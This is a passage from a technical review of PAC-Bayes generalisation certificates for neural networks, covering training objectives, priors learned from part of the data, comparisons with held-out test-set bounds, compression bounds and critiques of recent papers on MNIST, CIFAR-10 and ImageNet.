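The exact gradient did not immediately give the best 0-1 certificate. García-Pérez and colleagues trained the fully connected MNIST network with f_quad, their own closed form L + K + √(2LK), and the exact inverse. The exact inverse gave the lowest certificate for the bounded cross-entropy, 0.165, compared with 0.167 and 0.171 for the other two. But its 0-1 certificate was 0.356, higher than the 0.335 from their closed form.

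The right balance between sample error and divergence depends on the loss. In these networks, the 0-1 error is about 3.5 times the bounded cross-entropy, so reducing the cross-entropy by 0.01 removes about 3.5 percentage points of error. At the final network trained on the exact inverse, the cross-entropy bound gives K a weight of 0.86 relative to the loss, while the 0-1 bound would give it only about 0.37. Training therefore kept the posterior too close to the prior.

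The correction is to approximate the gradient of the 0-1 certificate. The 0-1 error has no useful gradient, so García-Pérez and colleagues approximate the error as m times the cross-entropy, where m is the running average of the 0-1 error divided by that of the cross-entropy. They then put the 0-1 values of p and q into the formula and replace ∇p with m times the gradient of the cross-entropy. A straight line fits the relationship between the two losses well in their training runs. It also fits the four fully connected networks of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose ratios of 0-1 error to cross-entropy all lie between 3.4 and 3.6.

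| Objective | Uncorrected | Corrected for 0-1 loss | With a tuned KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_quad | 0.425 | 0.345 ± 0.021 | 0.315 |
| L + K + √(2LK) | 0.335 | 0.329 ± 0.005 | 0.315 |
| Exact inverse | 0.356 | 0.325 ± 0.006 | 0.315 |

The entries are 0-1 certificates, and the ranges are two standard deviations over ten random seeds. The correction improved the results for all three objectives, and the exact inverse then did slightly better than the other two. The correction also raised the exact inverse's cross-entropy certificate from 0.165 to 0.205, as expected when training uses a different loss.

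### Why the tuned objectives agree

Once García-Pérez and colleagues tuned a coefficient on the KL term K, the choice of objective no longer mattered, as they had predicted. The gradient of every objective here is a weighted sum of ∇L and ∇K. At a minimum of the ideal objective, the two parts cancel, so the gradient is zero. For any other objective, some coefficient on K gives the same ratio of weights at that point, so the parts cancel there too. This doesn't guarantee that training will find that point, but on MNIST it evidently got close. The best coefficient was sometimes above 1, so they prefer the term "KL-modulating" to the usual "KL-attenuating".

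The tuned networks have divergences from about 6,400 to 7,000 nats and training errors, calculated from the certificates, between about 11.0% and 11.8%. The f_quad network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues has a divergence of 8,300 nats and a training error of 9.5%, and its certificate is also 0.315. The certificate is evidently quite flat around its minimum, so several combinations of error and divergence give about the same certificate.

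That older result also matters for judging the 2025 improvement. García-Pérez and colleagues got a certificate of 0.425 from uncorrected f_quad, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already got 0.3155 from the same objective and architecture. Calculated from the published figures, f_quad is about 0.196 for the network with the 0.425 certificate and 0.330 for the one with the 0.3155 certificate. The older network therefore has a much smaller certificate but is far from minimising the objective it was trained on. Even the network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with f_classic has a lower f_quad value than that, 0.241.

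Incomplete training may explain this. Rivasplata and colleagues found that the divergence rises quickly at first and falls later, and that training converged after around 100,000 steps. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained for 24,000 steps. Stopping while the divergence is still high acts much like giving the KL term less weight, and choosing settings by their 0-1 certificate would favour runs that stopped when that certificate was small. García-Pérez and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs, though, so a difference in learning rate or batch size would have to explain the rest.

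If this is right, the older search over coefficients had already made the correction by accident. The exact gradient and the 0-1 correction are still useful because they get close to the best certificate without that search. They don't quite match it, since the corrected exact inverse averaged 0.325 against 0.315 after tuning, though some of that gap may be luck because the tuned figures come without a range over seeds. The exact gradient made more difference on CIFAR-10, where training with the other corrected objectives sometimes left the posterior at the prior.

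Three different objectives, once tuned, gave this MNIST network the same certificate to three decimal places, 0.315, which suggests that a better objective would lower it only slightly. The remaining gap to the test error depends on what all these runs had in common: a prior centred on random weights, independent Gaussian noise on each weight, the architecture and the 60,000 examples. Switching to the convolutional network lowered the certificate by 0.1.

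## Priors learned from part of the data, and the comparison with a held-out test set

Centring the prior on trained weights instead of random ones lowers the certificate of the fully connected MNIST network from 0.3155 to 0.0279. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got this result by training the prior's centre on half of the 60,000 training images and evaluating the bound on the other half. They could instead have used that other half as an ordinary test set, which would have given a smaller bound in nearly all the published cases.

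### How the split works

1. Train an ordinary network on one part of the data. Its weights become the means of the prior, and a single hand-picked standard deviation sets the prior's width.
2. Start the posterior at the prior and train it on all the data.
3. Evaluate the bound on the part that the prior never saw. This part is the certification sample, and both L̂(Q) and n must come from it alone.

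The theorem requires the prior to be independent only of the certification sample. Conditional on the data used to learn the prior, the prior is fixed and the remaining examples are still an i.i.d. sample from the same distribution. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ, whatever data the prior was learned from. The posterior may still depend on all the data.

Training the prior on half of the 60,000 examples leaves n = 30,000 for the certificate, so each nat of divergence adds twice as much to K. If the data-free network's divergence had stayed at 8,300 nats, K would have risen from 0.138 to 0.277. A split helps only if it shrinks the divergence by a larger factor than it shrinks n.

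In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid splitting the data by training the prior on all of it. They used a noisy training method that limits how much the prior can depend on any single example (differential privacy), and added a correction to the bound for using the data twice. Their best MNIST certificate was 0.21, for a network with a test error of 0.12. A network with a test error of 0.06 had a certificate of 0.65. The privacy guarantee held only in the limit of infinitely long training. Training the prior on a separate part of the data is simpler and works much better.

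### Certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

These are the MNIST results when half of the data is used to learn the prior. The last column gives the test error of the prior's mean, the ordinary network from step 1.

| Network and objective | Certificate | KL/n | Test error, stochastic network | Test error, prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, f_quad | 0.0279 | 0.0010 | 2.02% | 2.02% |
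| Fully connected, f_classic | 0.0284 | 0.0001 | 2.30% | 2.02% |
| Fully connected, f_lambda | 0.0354 | 0.0054 | 1.96% | 2.02% |
| Fully connected, f_bbb | 0.0968 | 0.0704 | 1.79% | 2.02% |
| Convolutional, f_quad | 0.0155 | 0.0001 | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| Convolutional, f_classic | 0.0166 | 0.0000 | 1.23% | 1.04% |
| Convolutional, f_lambda | 0.0186 | 0.0010 | 1.06% | 1.04% |
| Convolutional, f_bbb | 0.0538 | 0.0398 | 1.04% | 1.04% |

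The best certificates are within a percentage point of the test error, so they count as tight by any reasonable standard. The divergence per example fell from 0.138 with the data-free prior to 0.001. (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues seem to have used the full training set as n when computing these certificates, which makes them slightly too small.)

On CIFAR-10, they tried putting 50% and 70% of the 50,000 training images into the prior, which left 25,000 and 15,000 for certification. f_classic gave the lowest certificate in all six cases:

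| Layers | Data in the prior | Certificate | KL/n | Test error, stochastic network | Test error, prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.2901 | 0.0035 | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| 9 | 70% | 0.2377 | 0.0004 | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| 13 | 50% | 0.2127 | 0.0009 | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| 13 | 70% | 0.1758 | 0.0002 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.1954 | 0.0007 | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 15 | 70% | 0.1667 | 0.0003 | 14.8% | 14.9% |

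The 70% split gave the tightest certificate every time, even though it left fewer images for certification. The extra images made the prior 2 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate, which tightened the certificate more than a larger n would have.

### How much data the prior needs

In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) varied the share of the training data used to learn the prior, on MNIST and five smaller tabular datasets. The table gives the certificates for each share.

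| Dataset (training examples) | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse (3,000) | 0.531 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.291 | 0.305 | 0.345 |
| Spambase (3,700) | 0.485 | 0.213 | 0.197 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Har (8,200) | 0.789 | 0.072 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Mammography (8,900) | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Electricity (36,200) | 0.441 | 0.244 | 0.234 | 0.233 | – | 0.223 |
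| MNIST (60,000) | 0.321 | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

(The published 75% entry for Electricity is 0.028, the same as for MNIST and evidently a misprint.)

Learning the prior from even 10% of the data greatly improves the certificate on most of these datasets. The best share to use for the prior depends on the size of the dataset. With a few thousand examples, it is about half, because using 90% would leave only 300 or 400 examples for certification. A dataset with tens of thousands of examples still has enough left for certification when 90% of them are used for the prior.

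The way the prior is trained also affects the certificate. A prior overfits easily, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, consistently helped. They also set aside 5% of the prior's data to choose the best version of the prior. This lowered the certificate on four of the six datasets, and the posterior could still train on those examples. In a test with less data, they cut MNIST to a quarter of its size and gave the prior only 10% of what remained. Training the prior with mixup, which augments the data by blending pairs of images, lowered the certificate there from 0.110 to 0.065.

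Everything that improves the certificate here is something that makes the prior a better classifier.

### The objection: this is a test set

In most rows of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tables, the posterior is barely more accurate than the prior's mean. Nearly all the useful learning came from the data used to train the prior, and the certification sample mostly served to check the result. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call the procedure "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". They add that a narrow prior, which a tight certificate needs, more or less forces the posterior to stay where it started.

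A posterior can move further from the prior, but its certificate then gets worse. With the 9-layer CIFAR-10 network and half of the data used to learn the prior, training with f_lambda lowered the test error from the prior's 25.2% to 23.1% and gave a certificate of 0.373. Training with f_classic gave a lower certificate, 0.290, but learned nothing useful from the second half of the data. Training with f_bbb lowered the test error to 22.0%, with a certificate of 0.863.

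If the posterior equals the prior, a PAC-Bayes certificate is a looser test-set bound, because of the log(2√n) term and the Monte Carlo margin. With 30,000 examples and a total failure probability of 0.035, a network with a 2.02% error on the sample would have a test-set bound of 2.24% and a PAC-Bayes bound of 2.53%. Even with zero KL divergence from the prior, the posterior would have to reduce the error below 1.8% to match the test-set bound.

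Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two methods in fourteen published experiments. They assumed that the prior's mean would have the same error on the certification sample as on the official test set, then computed the Chernoff form of the test-set bound at the same failure probability. Their table lists 30,000 and 18,000 certification images for the two CIFAR-10 splits, which would be correct if CIFAR-10 had 60,000 training images. It has 50,000, so the last column below uses 25,000 and 15,000.

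| Experiment | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound, as published | Test-set bound, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.0279 | 0.0224 | |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0155 | 0.0120 | |
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.034 | 0.0274 | |
| Spambase | 0.140 | 0.0941 | |
| Bioresponse | 0.318 | 0.291 | |
| Har | 0.035 | 0.0307 | |
| Mammography | 0.022 | 0.0202 | |
| Electricity | 0.223 | 0.2290 | |
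| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% | 0.2901 | 0.2583 | 0.2590 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 0.2377 | 0.2249 | 0.2257 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 0.2127 | 0.1973 | 0.1979 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 0.1758 | 0.1649 | 0.1665 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 0.1954 | 0.1744 | 0.1750 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 0.1667 | 0.1560 | 0.1566 |

The 13-layer correction, which also fixes a transposed digit in the prior's error, changes very little. The test-set bound is lower in thirteen of the fourteen cases, and the exact binomial calculation would lower it slightly further.

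The comparison slightly favors the test set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose the prior's learning rate, momentum and dropout by looking at the final certificate, so the certification sample influenced which prior they kept. A strict test-set bound must account for this choice among 30 combinations of settings, which adds log 30 ≈ 3.4 nats to its log(1/0.035) term and roughly doubles it. For the fully connected MNIST network, this raises the bound from 0.0224 to 0.0233. The corrected bound also stays below the PAC-Bayes certificate for the convolutional network and for all six CIFAR-10 networks. The PAC-Bayes certificates would need the same correction.

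On Electricity, the one exception, learning the posterior reduced the test error from 22.1% for the prior's mean to 21.4% for the stochastic posterior. But this exception depends on a poor prior. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used their validation step on the same dataset, the test error of the prior's mean fell to 20.5% and the certificate to 0.221. With that prior, the test-set bound would be about 0.213, which is lower than the certificate.

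Someone who only wants a low bound would also not train on just half of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained ordinary networks on about 95% of the training images, and these had test errors of 1.52% for the fully connected MNIST architecture and 14.1% for the 15-layer CIFAR-10 one. On the 10,000 official test images, this gives bounds of about 0.019 and 0.151, compared with certificates of 0.028 and 0.167. (This uses 10,000 labelled images that the certificates did not, so it isn't an equal contest.)

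### Self-certified learning with little data

The main hope for PAC-Bayes is to use all the available data both to train a predictor and to certify it tightly, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call self-certified learning. This should matter most when data are scarce, because holding out even a few examples then makes the network noticeably worse, and a small test set gives a loose bound.

In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes certificates with test-set bounds on Spambase, Bioresponse, Har and Mammography, after randomly deleting up to 98% of each dataset. For the test-set bound, they trained an ordinary network on 90% of the remaining examples and computed the bound on the other 10%. For the certificate, they trained a stochastic network on all the remaining examples, using 50% to 80% of them to learn the prior. The certificates were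 clearly tighter when they deleted at least 75% of the data. On the smallest versions of Spambase (92 examples) and Bioresponse (75 examples), the test-set bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8, while the certificates were below 0.2 for Spambase and below 0.5 for Bioresponse. They conclude that self-certified learning has been achieved for small datasets.

This comparison has two problems. The first is that the test set had only nine examples (10% of 92), while PAC-Bayes could use up to 46 for certification. With a test set of 46, a network that got seven wrong would have a bound of about 0.32, far below 0.7. The reported results are similar with 20% held out, but that is still only 18 examples.

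The certificates also look too good. With 46 certification examples, the log term alone makes K about 0.137. A certificate below 0.2 then requires a posterior that is identical to the prior and makes at most one error in 46. The prior would have to reach this accuracy after training on only the other 46 examples, but in the experiments on split size, a Spambase prior trained on about 370 examples still had an error of 18%. For Bioresponse, a certificate below 0.5 requires an error of at most 22% on the certification sample, again with no divergence from the prior. An ordinary network trained on nearly the whole dataset had a test error of 22.9%. These certificates are hard to reconcile with the formula, and anyone who wants to rely on them should recompute them first.

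Foong and colleagues had made a more controlled comparison, with a different result. They generated simple classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and as few as 30 examples each. For each type of bound, they trained a separate learning algorithm on 80,000 such tasks to make that bound as small as possible on average. They also varied the share of data used for the prior, or for the training set, from 0 to 80%. This setup tests how tight each bound can get when the learning algorithm and the data split are tuned in its favour.

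The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the data to learn the prior, were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest. The two forms of test-set bound differ substantially at this scale. For one error on 18 test examples and a failure probability of 0.1, the Chernoff bound is 0.24 and the binomial bound is 0.20. When the posterior equals the prior, the standard PAC-Bayes proof can at best match the Chernoff bound, so learning the posterior has to tighten the PAC-Bayes bound enough to make up this difference before it can match the binomial bound.

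Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real data and a different way of training. The uneven test sets and the doubtful certificates seem at least as likely to explain it. Langford had also found test-set bounds to be tighter on real datasets of around 145 examples.

One of Foong and colleagues' results does favour PAC-Bayes. At the 40% split, the test-set learner's true risk was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes learner, because it had trained on only 12 of the 30 examples. Its guarantee was still better, which matters more if we need to prove that a network is good rather than just have a good one.

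### Why a learned prior beats the best data-free one

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues give a theoretical case for learning priors from data in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020). They ask how small the KL term can be on average with the best possible prior in linear PAC-Bayes bounds, which are weighted sums of the sample error and KL/n.

With the best prior chosen without data, the expected KL divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the trained weights, which measures how much information the weights contain about the sample. If the prior is chosen using part of the sample, only the additional information about the rest counts. Suppose the weights contain 6,000 nats of information about 60,000 examples, and 5,900 of those nats come from the first 30,000 examples. The best data-free prior gives 6,000/60,000 = 0.1 nats per example. The best prior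 based on the first half gives 100/30,000 ≈ 0.003, since the bound then uses only the other 30,000 examples. If both halves contributed equally, both priors would give 0.1 and splitting the data wouldn't help.

A learned prior helps when the examples used to learn it disproportionately influence the weights. This is plausible for gradient descent, where the early steps roughly determine the final weights. Dziugaite and colleagues construct a case with noisy data in which the early examples affect the weights so strongly that even the best data-free prior gives a vacuous bound, while the best prior learned from data gives a non-vacuous one.

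This explains the drop from 0.3155 to 0.0279, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a bound computed from a held-out test set has no KL term. According to Foong and colleagues, Dziugaite and colleagues themselves say that a test set would have given tighter bounds.

### Updating the prior in stages

The split also removes the examples that trained the prior from n, so any confidence they could have added is lost. Repeating the split, with a new prior for each batch of data, makes this worse because only the last batch counts towards n.

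*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, offers a way around this. They write the posterior's risk as

L(Q) = [ L(Q) − γ L(Q0) ] + γ L(Q0),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the posterior's excess risk over a scaled-down version of the prior's risk, and they bound it with PAC-Bayes. The prior was itself the posterior of an earlier stage, so they bound L(Q0) in the same way, and so on back to a data-free prior. If an earlier stage has certified the prior at 0.030, γ is 0.5 and the excess is at most 0.010, the new certificate is 0.010 + 0.015 = 0.025.

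This works because the next stage reuses the bound on the prior's loss, and multiplying that bound by γ also shrinks its slack. The excess loss on an example can take four values: 1 if only the posterior is wrong, 1−γ if both are, 0 if neither is, and −γ if only the prior is. The ordinary kl bound is designed for two values, so Wu and colleagues extended the split-kl inequality to handle several.

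Zhang's 2024 thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, which includes this work as a chapter, reports that the method significantly outperformed earlier ones in experiments. The method is the most promising of the replies to Picard-Weibel and colleagues because it addresses a real inefficiency. But outperforming earlier PAC-Bayes methods is not enough to answer their objection, since a held-out test set also outperforms those methods.

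### Which method to use

If we can hold out a few thousand examples without making the network noticeably worse, we should use them as a test set and compute the exact binomial bound. This bound is tighter, applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights, and takes one pass over the test data instead of 150,000 random draws of the weights. Tuning is not a strong reason to prefer PAC-Bayes either. PAC-Bayes lets us choose among posteriors without a further correction, but choosing the best of 1,000 networks on a test set adds only log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats to the log(1/δ) term. With 10,000 test images and a test error of 1.52%, this raises the bound from about 1.9% to 2.1%.

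A test-set bound covers only the network that was tested. Retraining on all the data, including the test set, probably gives a better network, but the bound doesn't cover that network.

PAC-Bayes is worth trying when data are so scarce that holding some out clearly hurts, or when the network we intend to use must learn from every example and still have a guarantee. The split also gives us a test-set bound with little extra computation, because we can evaluate the prior's mean on the certification sample. We should compute both bounds, giving each half of the allowed failure probability so that we can choose either one afterwards. If the PAC-Bayes certificate is lower, the posterior has learned enough from the certification sample to offset its divergence from the prior. Otherwise, the prior's mean has the better guarantee, and the only reason to keep the posterior is that we expect it to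 be more accurate than its certificate guarantees.

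## Where certificates stay loose on image classification

With a data-free prior, the fully connected MNIST network has a certificate of 0.316, while an ordinary network of the same architecture has a test error of 0.015. The stochastic network's test error is 0.092, so about a quarter of the gap is a real loss of accuracy and the rest comes from the bound.

### The parts of the gap on MNIST

We can split the gap between the ordinary network's test error and the certificate into steps. Fixing the stochastic network's weights at their means removes the noise, so any excess error over the ordinary network comes mostly from training that kept the weights close to the prior. Restoring the noise gives the stochastic network's test error. The KL penalty, the log term and the Monte Carlo margin account for the rest of the gap.

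The table does this in percentage points for three networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the first two with f_quad, and García-Pérez and colleagues trained the third with their closed form L + K + √(2LK). The last three quantities in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | Fully connected, f_quad | Convolutional, f_quad | Fully connected, L + K + √(2LK) |
|---|---|---|---|
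| Test error after ordinary training | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Weights kept near the prior | +4.1 | +1.7 | +8.1 |
| Weight noise | +3.6 | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Training error in place of test error | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| KL penalty | +21.9 | +16.1 | +16.0 |
| Log term | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Monte Carlo margin | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Certificate | 31.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |

The log term and the Monte Carlo margin together add less than half a percentage point to these certificates, so a theorem without the log term, evaluated with unlimited computing power, would barely tighten them.

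The KL penalty and the test error trade off against each other. The third network's divergence is about 3,900 nats, less than half of the first network's 8,300, so its KL penalty is six points smaller. But its test error is seven points higher, and its certificate is slightly worse. Training with f_bbb gives a lower test error but a much higher certificate. The KL divergence therefore accounts for nearly the whole gap, directly by adding 16 to 22 points and indirectly because keeping it that low makes these networks less accurate.

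The last layer may account for much of the damage from noise. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its weights. The network's accuracy fell to 67%. Accuracy was still 84% when they bypassed the last layer and gave each image the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. Networks trained under noise from the start, as PAC-Bayes networks are, may be less fragile.

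### CIFAR-10 with data-free priors

On CIFAR-10, the certificates are much worse. García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on the exact kl inverse, with their correction for the 0-1 loss:

| Layers | Parameters | Training error | KL in nats | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 58.7% | 2,550 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 315,722 | 57.6% | 3,850 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 12,266 | 60.1% | 2,800 | 0.756 |

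Training error contributes more to the certificate than the KL penalty does, the reverse of what happens on MNIST. For the first network, the KL penalty adds only about 15 points and the training error accounts for the other 59, so the certificate would be 0.587 even if the divergence were zero. An ordinary 15-layer network has a test error of 14.1% on this task, but it has about 1,300 times as many parameters. García-Pérez and colleagues give no CIFAR-10 test errors, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from the small architecture and how much from the noise and the prior.

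The paper attributes the looseness to a KL term that grows with the number of parameters, but its table only weakly supports this. The second network has 32 times as many parameters as the first, yet its KL divergence is only 1.5 times as large. The bigger problem is that the extra parameters reduced the training error by just one point.

With nine or more layers, the posterior stayed at the prior, so the KL divergence was zero and the network guessed at random. García-Pérez and colleagues call the resulting bounds vacuous, although a network that guesses among ten classes gets a certificate of about 0.91, which is useless but still below 1. The 5-layer network's posterior also stayed at the prior when they trained it on either of the two closed-form objectives.

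A likely reason is that the first nats of divergence raise the bound the most, because the kl inverse rises very steeply when K is close to zero. For a network with an error of 90%, one nat of divergence must lower the training error by about 0.03 percentage points to keep the bound from rising. For the network in the table's first row, 0.003 points are enough. A deep network with random weights probably improves too slowly at first to offset the larger increase, so gradient descent on the bound pushes it back to the prior.

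García-Pérez and colleagues say that their bounds are the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR-10. As stated, this is wrong, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached a bound of 0.167 with data-learned priors. García-Pérez and colleagues set that method aside because they consider it equivalent to a train-test split.

The claim also fails for data-free priors. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, had certified a compressed CIFAR-10 network at 0.582 without using any data to choose the prior. They also ran the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with a data-free prior and got 0.899, which is technically non-vacuous but no better than guessing. The narrower achievement that remains is obtaining certificates clearly better than guessing for CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian weights and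 a data-free prior.

### Description length in place of the KL

Lotfi and colleagues used a compression bound, which is the Occam bound with a carefully designed code. We fix the code before seeing the data. Each bit of a network's description adds log 2 nats to the penalty, so one kilobyte (8,192 bits) adds about 5,700 nats.

Storing every weight as a 32-bit number takes far too many bits, so the bound is useful only if a much shorter description gives a network that still works.

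Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard compression tools to get short descriptions of neural networks. On MNIST, they started with LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 parameters. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights, rounded the rest to 16 shared values, and encoded the positions of the surviving weights. The compressed network took up 8.1 kilobytes.

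They then added Gaussian noise to the surviving weights, because weights that needn't be exact add less to the KL divergence. This reduced the effective size to 6.2 kilobytes, and the bound was 46%.

The same approach gave the first non-vacuous bound for a realistic network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to an effective 350 kilobytes. The bound on its error was 96.5%, only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing. When the network had five guesses per image, the bound was 89%.

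Lotfi and colleagues shortened the descriptions much further by restricting training itself. They write the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a short vector. A random seed generates both θ₀ and P, so only w needs to be described. Training adjusts w and a small set of values to which its entries are rounded, and a variable-length code gives the most common values the fewest bits. The length of w is chosen to minimise the bound, at a cost of a few extra bits.

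When pruning replaced this restriction on training and the rest of the method stayed the same, the CIFAR-10 network took up 58 kilobytes instead of 1.2, and its bound was 100%.

The next table shows how much of each bound in the two papers comes from fit and how much from description length. Zhou and colleagues report the ImageNet training error of 35%. The other training errors are approximate values calculated from the published sizes and bounds.

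| Network | Size in kilobytes | Nats per example | Training error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Zhou and colleagues | 6.2 | 0.59 | under 1% | 46% |
| MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.036 | 4% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.14 | 32% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues | 350 | 1.55 | 35% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues | 46 | 0.21 | 74% | 94.1% |

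Lotfi and colleagues shortened the description of their ImageNet network by 87%, but the bound improved by only two or three percentage points because the compressed network gets roughly three quarters of the training images wrong. They give their best ImageNet bound as 94.1% in one place and 93.5% in another.

Starting from pretrained weights helps more. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random θ₀ with weights trained on ImageNet, the bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes. This prior is learned from ImageNet, so all 50,000 CIFAR images can still count towards the bound, provided that none of them appear in the pretraining data.

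They also tried priors learned from part of the target data, which gave certificates of 16.6% on CIFAR-10, 44.4% on CIFAR-100 and 40.9% on ImageNet. They think these certificates explain little, because with enough data in the prior, the best w was close to zero and the bound became a test-set bound for the prior's centre.

### What makes compression bounds tight

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined how the two parts of these bounds change with the number of training images. They found that the compressed network's training error was large, increased with the number of images and stayed close to its test error, while the KL divergence hardly changed. They conclude that the tightness of the bounds depends mainly on the error introduced by compression, and that the bounds reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises.

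The first finding agrees with the table above, at least for the harder datasets. Training error makes up more than half of the 58.2% bound on CIFAR-10 and nearly four fifths of the bound on ImageNet. An ordinary network can fit almost all of its training images, so the bound applies to a much worse network than the one people would use. On MNIST, however, the KL penalty contributes more to the bound than training error does.

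The flat KL divergence is weaker evidence, because Zhang and Louis kept the length of w fixed within each experiment, and a vector with a fixed number of entries needs about the same number of bits whatever the sample size. Lotfi and colleagues choose this length separately for each dataset, so the description can grow when a longer one helps. Their best networks take 0.4 kilobytes for MNIST, 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and 4.1 for CIFAR-100, so the divergence does reflect the dataset's difficulty.

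Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the 2022 paper, defended such bounds in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), arguing that they already explain much of what seems puzzling about large networks. A network can be flexible enough to fit random labels and still generalise on real data, as long as training favours simple solutions, meaning ones with a short description. The number of parameters doesn't by itself determine how well the network generalises.

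Experiments by Lotfi and colleagues support this. Convolutional networks compressed better than fully connected ones on CIFAR-10, but shuffling the pixels removed this advantage. With shuffled labels, no network that fitted the data was compressible, and every bound was 100%.

This is a good answer to the charge that the bounds explain nothing, but it doesn't make them useful certificates. Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds favour small networks, while larger ones usually generalise better. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-18 got an error bound of about 75%, compared with 58.2% for a much smaller network. Either large networks have short descriptions that nobody has found yet, or description length only partly explains generalisation.

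### Routes that avoid a divergence between weights

Several recent methods avoid measuring distance or description length in weight space. Zhang and Louis favour a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the entire training set, which determines the smallest KL divergence an error-free posterior can have. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the actual errors and ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. But they estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates an infinitely wide network. The bound also applies to a random choice among the functions that fit the data, so it gives no guarantee for the particular network that training produced.

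In *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for deep neural networks* (2025), Than and Phan divide the space of examples into regions in advance and base their bound on how the training examples fall into them. The method requires no weight noise, compression or held-out data, and they report non-vacuous bounds for standard pretrained ImageNet networks.

A network that has memorised random labels can have the same training error as one that has learned something, and the same number of training images in each region. A bound that depends only on these two quantities can't be valid for networks trained on the same data.

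*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026), a preprint, fails this check. It puts the prior on possible data distributions instead of weights. Drawing a data distribution from the prior and training on it gives one distribution over weights, and doing the same with the posterior gives another. The preprint correctly uses the data processing inequality to bound the KL divergence between these two distributions over weights by the divergence between the prior and posterior over data distributions.

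The problem arises when Vashishtha replaces the divergence between data distributions with one based only on how many training examples fall into each cell of a finite grid. Grouping examples into cells can only make the divergence smaller, so the replacement is no longer an upper bound on the divergence between weights. The full divergence is infinite when the prior's base distribution is continuous, because the posterior puts probability on the exact training examples and the prior almost never does.

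In the MNIST experiment, the grid divides up the images' features, so changing the labels doesn't change the penalty. A network that memorised random labels would therefore have no training error and get a low "certificate", although it would mislabel 90% of new digits. Vashishtha states the theorem for networks trained on the same data that the bound uses. This example disproves that claim, so the preprint's MNIST figures are not certificates.

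**Held-out folds and unlabelled images.** Göring and colleagues have a valid method with much better numbers. It bounds the error of an ordinary network with fixed weights, trained on all the labelled data. On CIFAR-10 it works like this:

1. Train the network we want to certify on all 50,000 labelled images.
2. Split the images into five folds of 10,000 and train five more networks, each without one of the folds.
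3. Build a nearest-neighbour classifier from a fold network's internal representation. On the fold that this network never saw, count how often the classifier is wrong and how often it disagrees with the fold network.
4. On the 10,000 official test images, count how often the fold network disagrees with the full network. This needs no labels.
5. Turn each of the three rates into an upper bound by kl inversion, and add the bounds.

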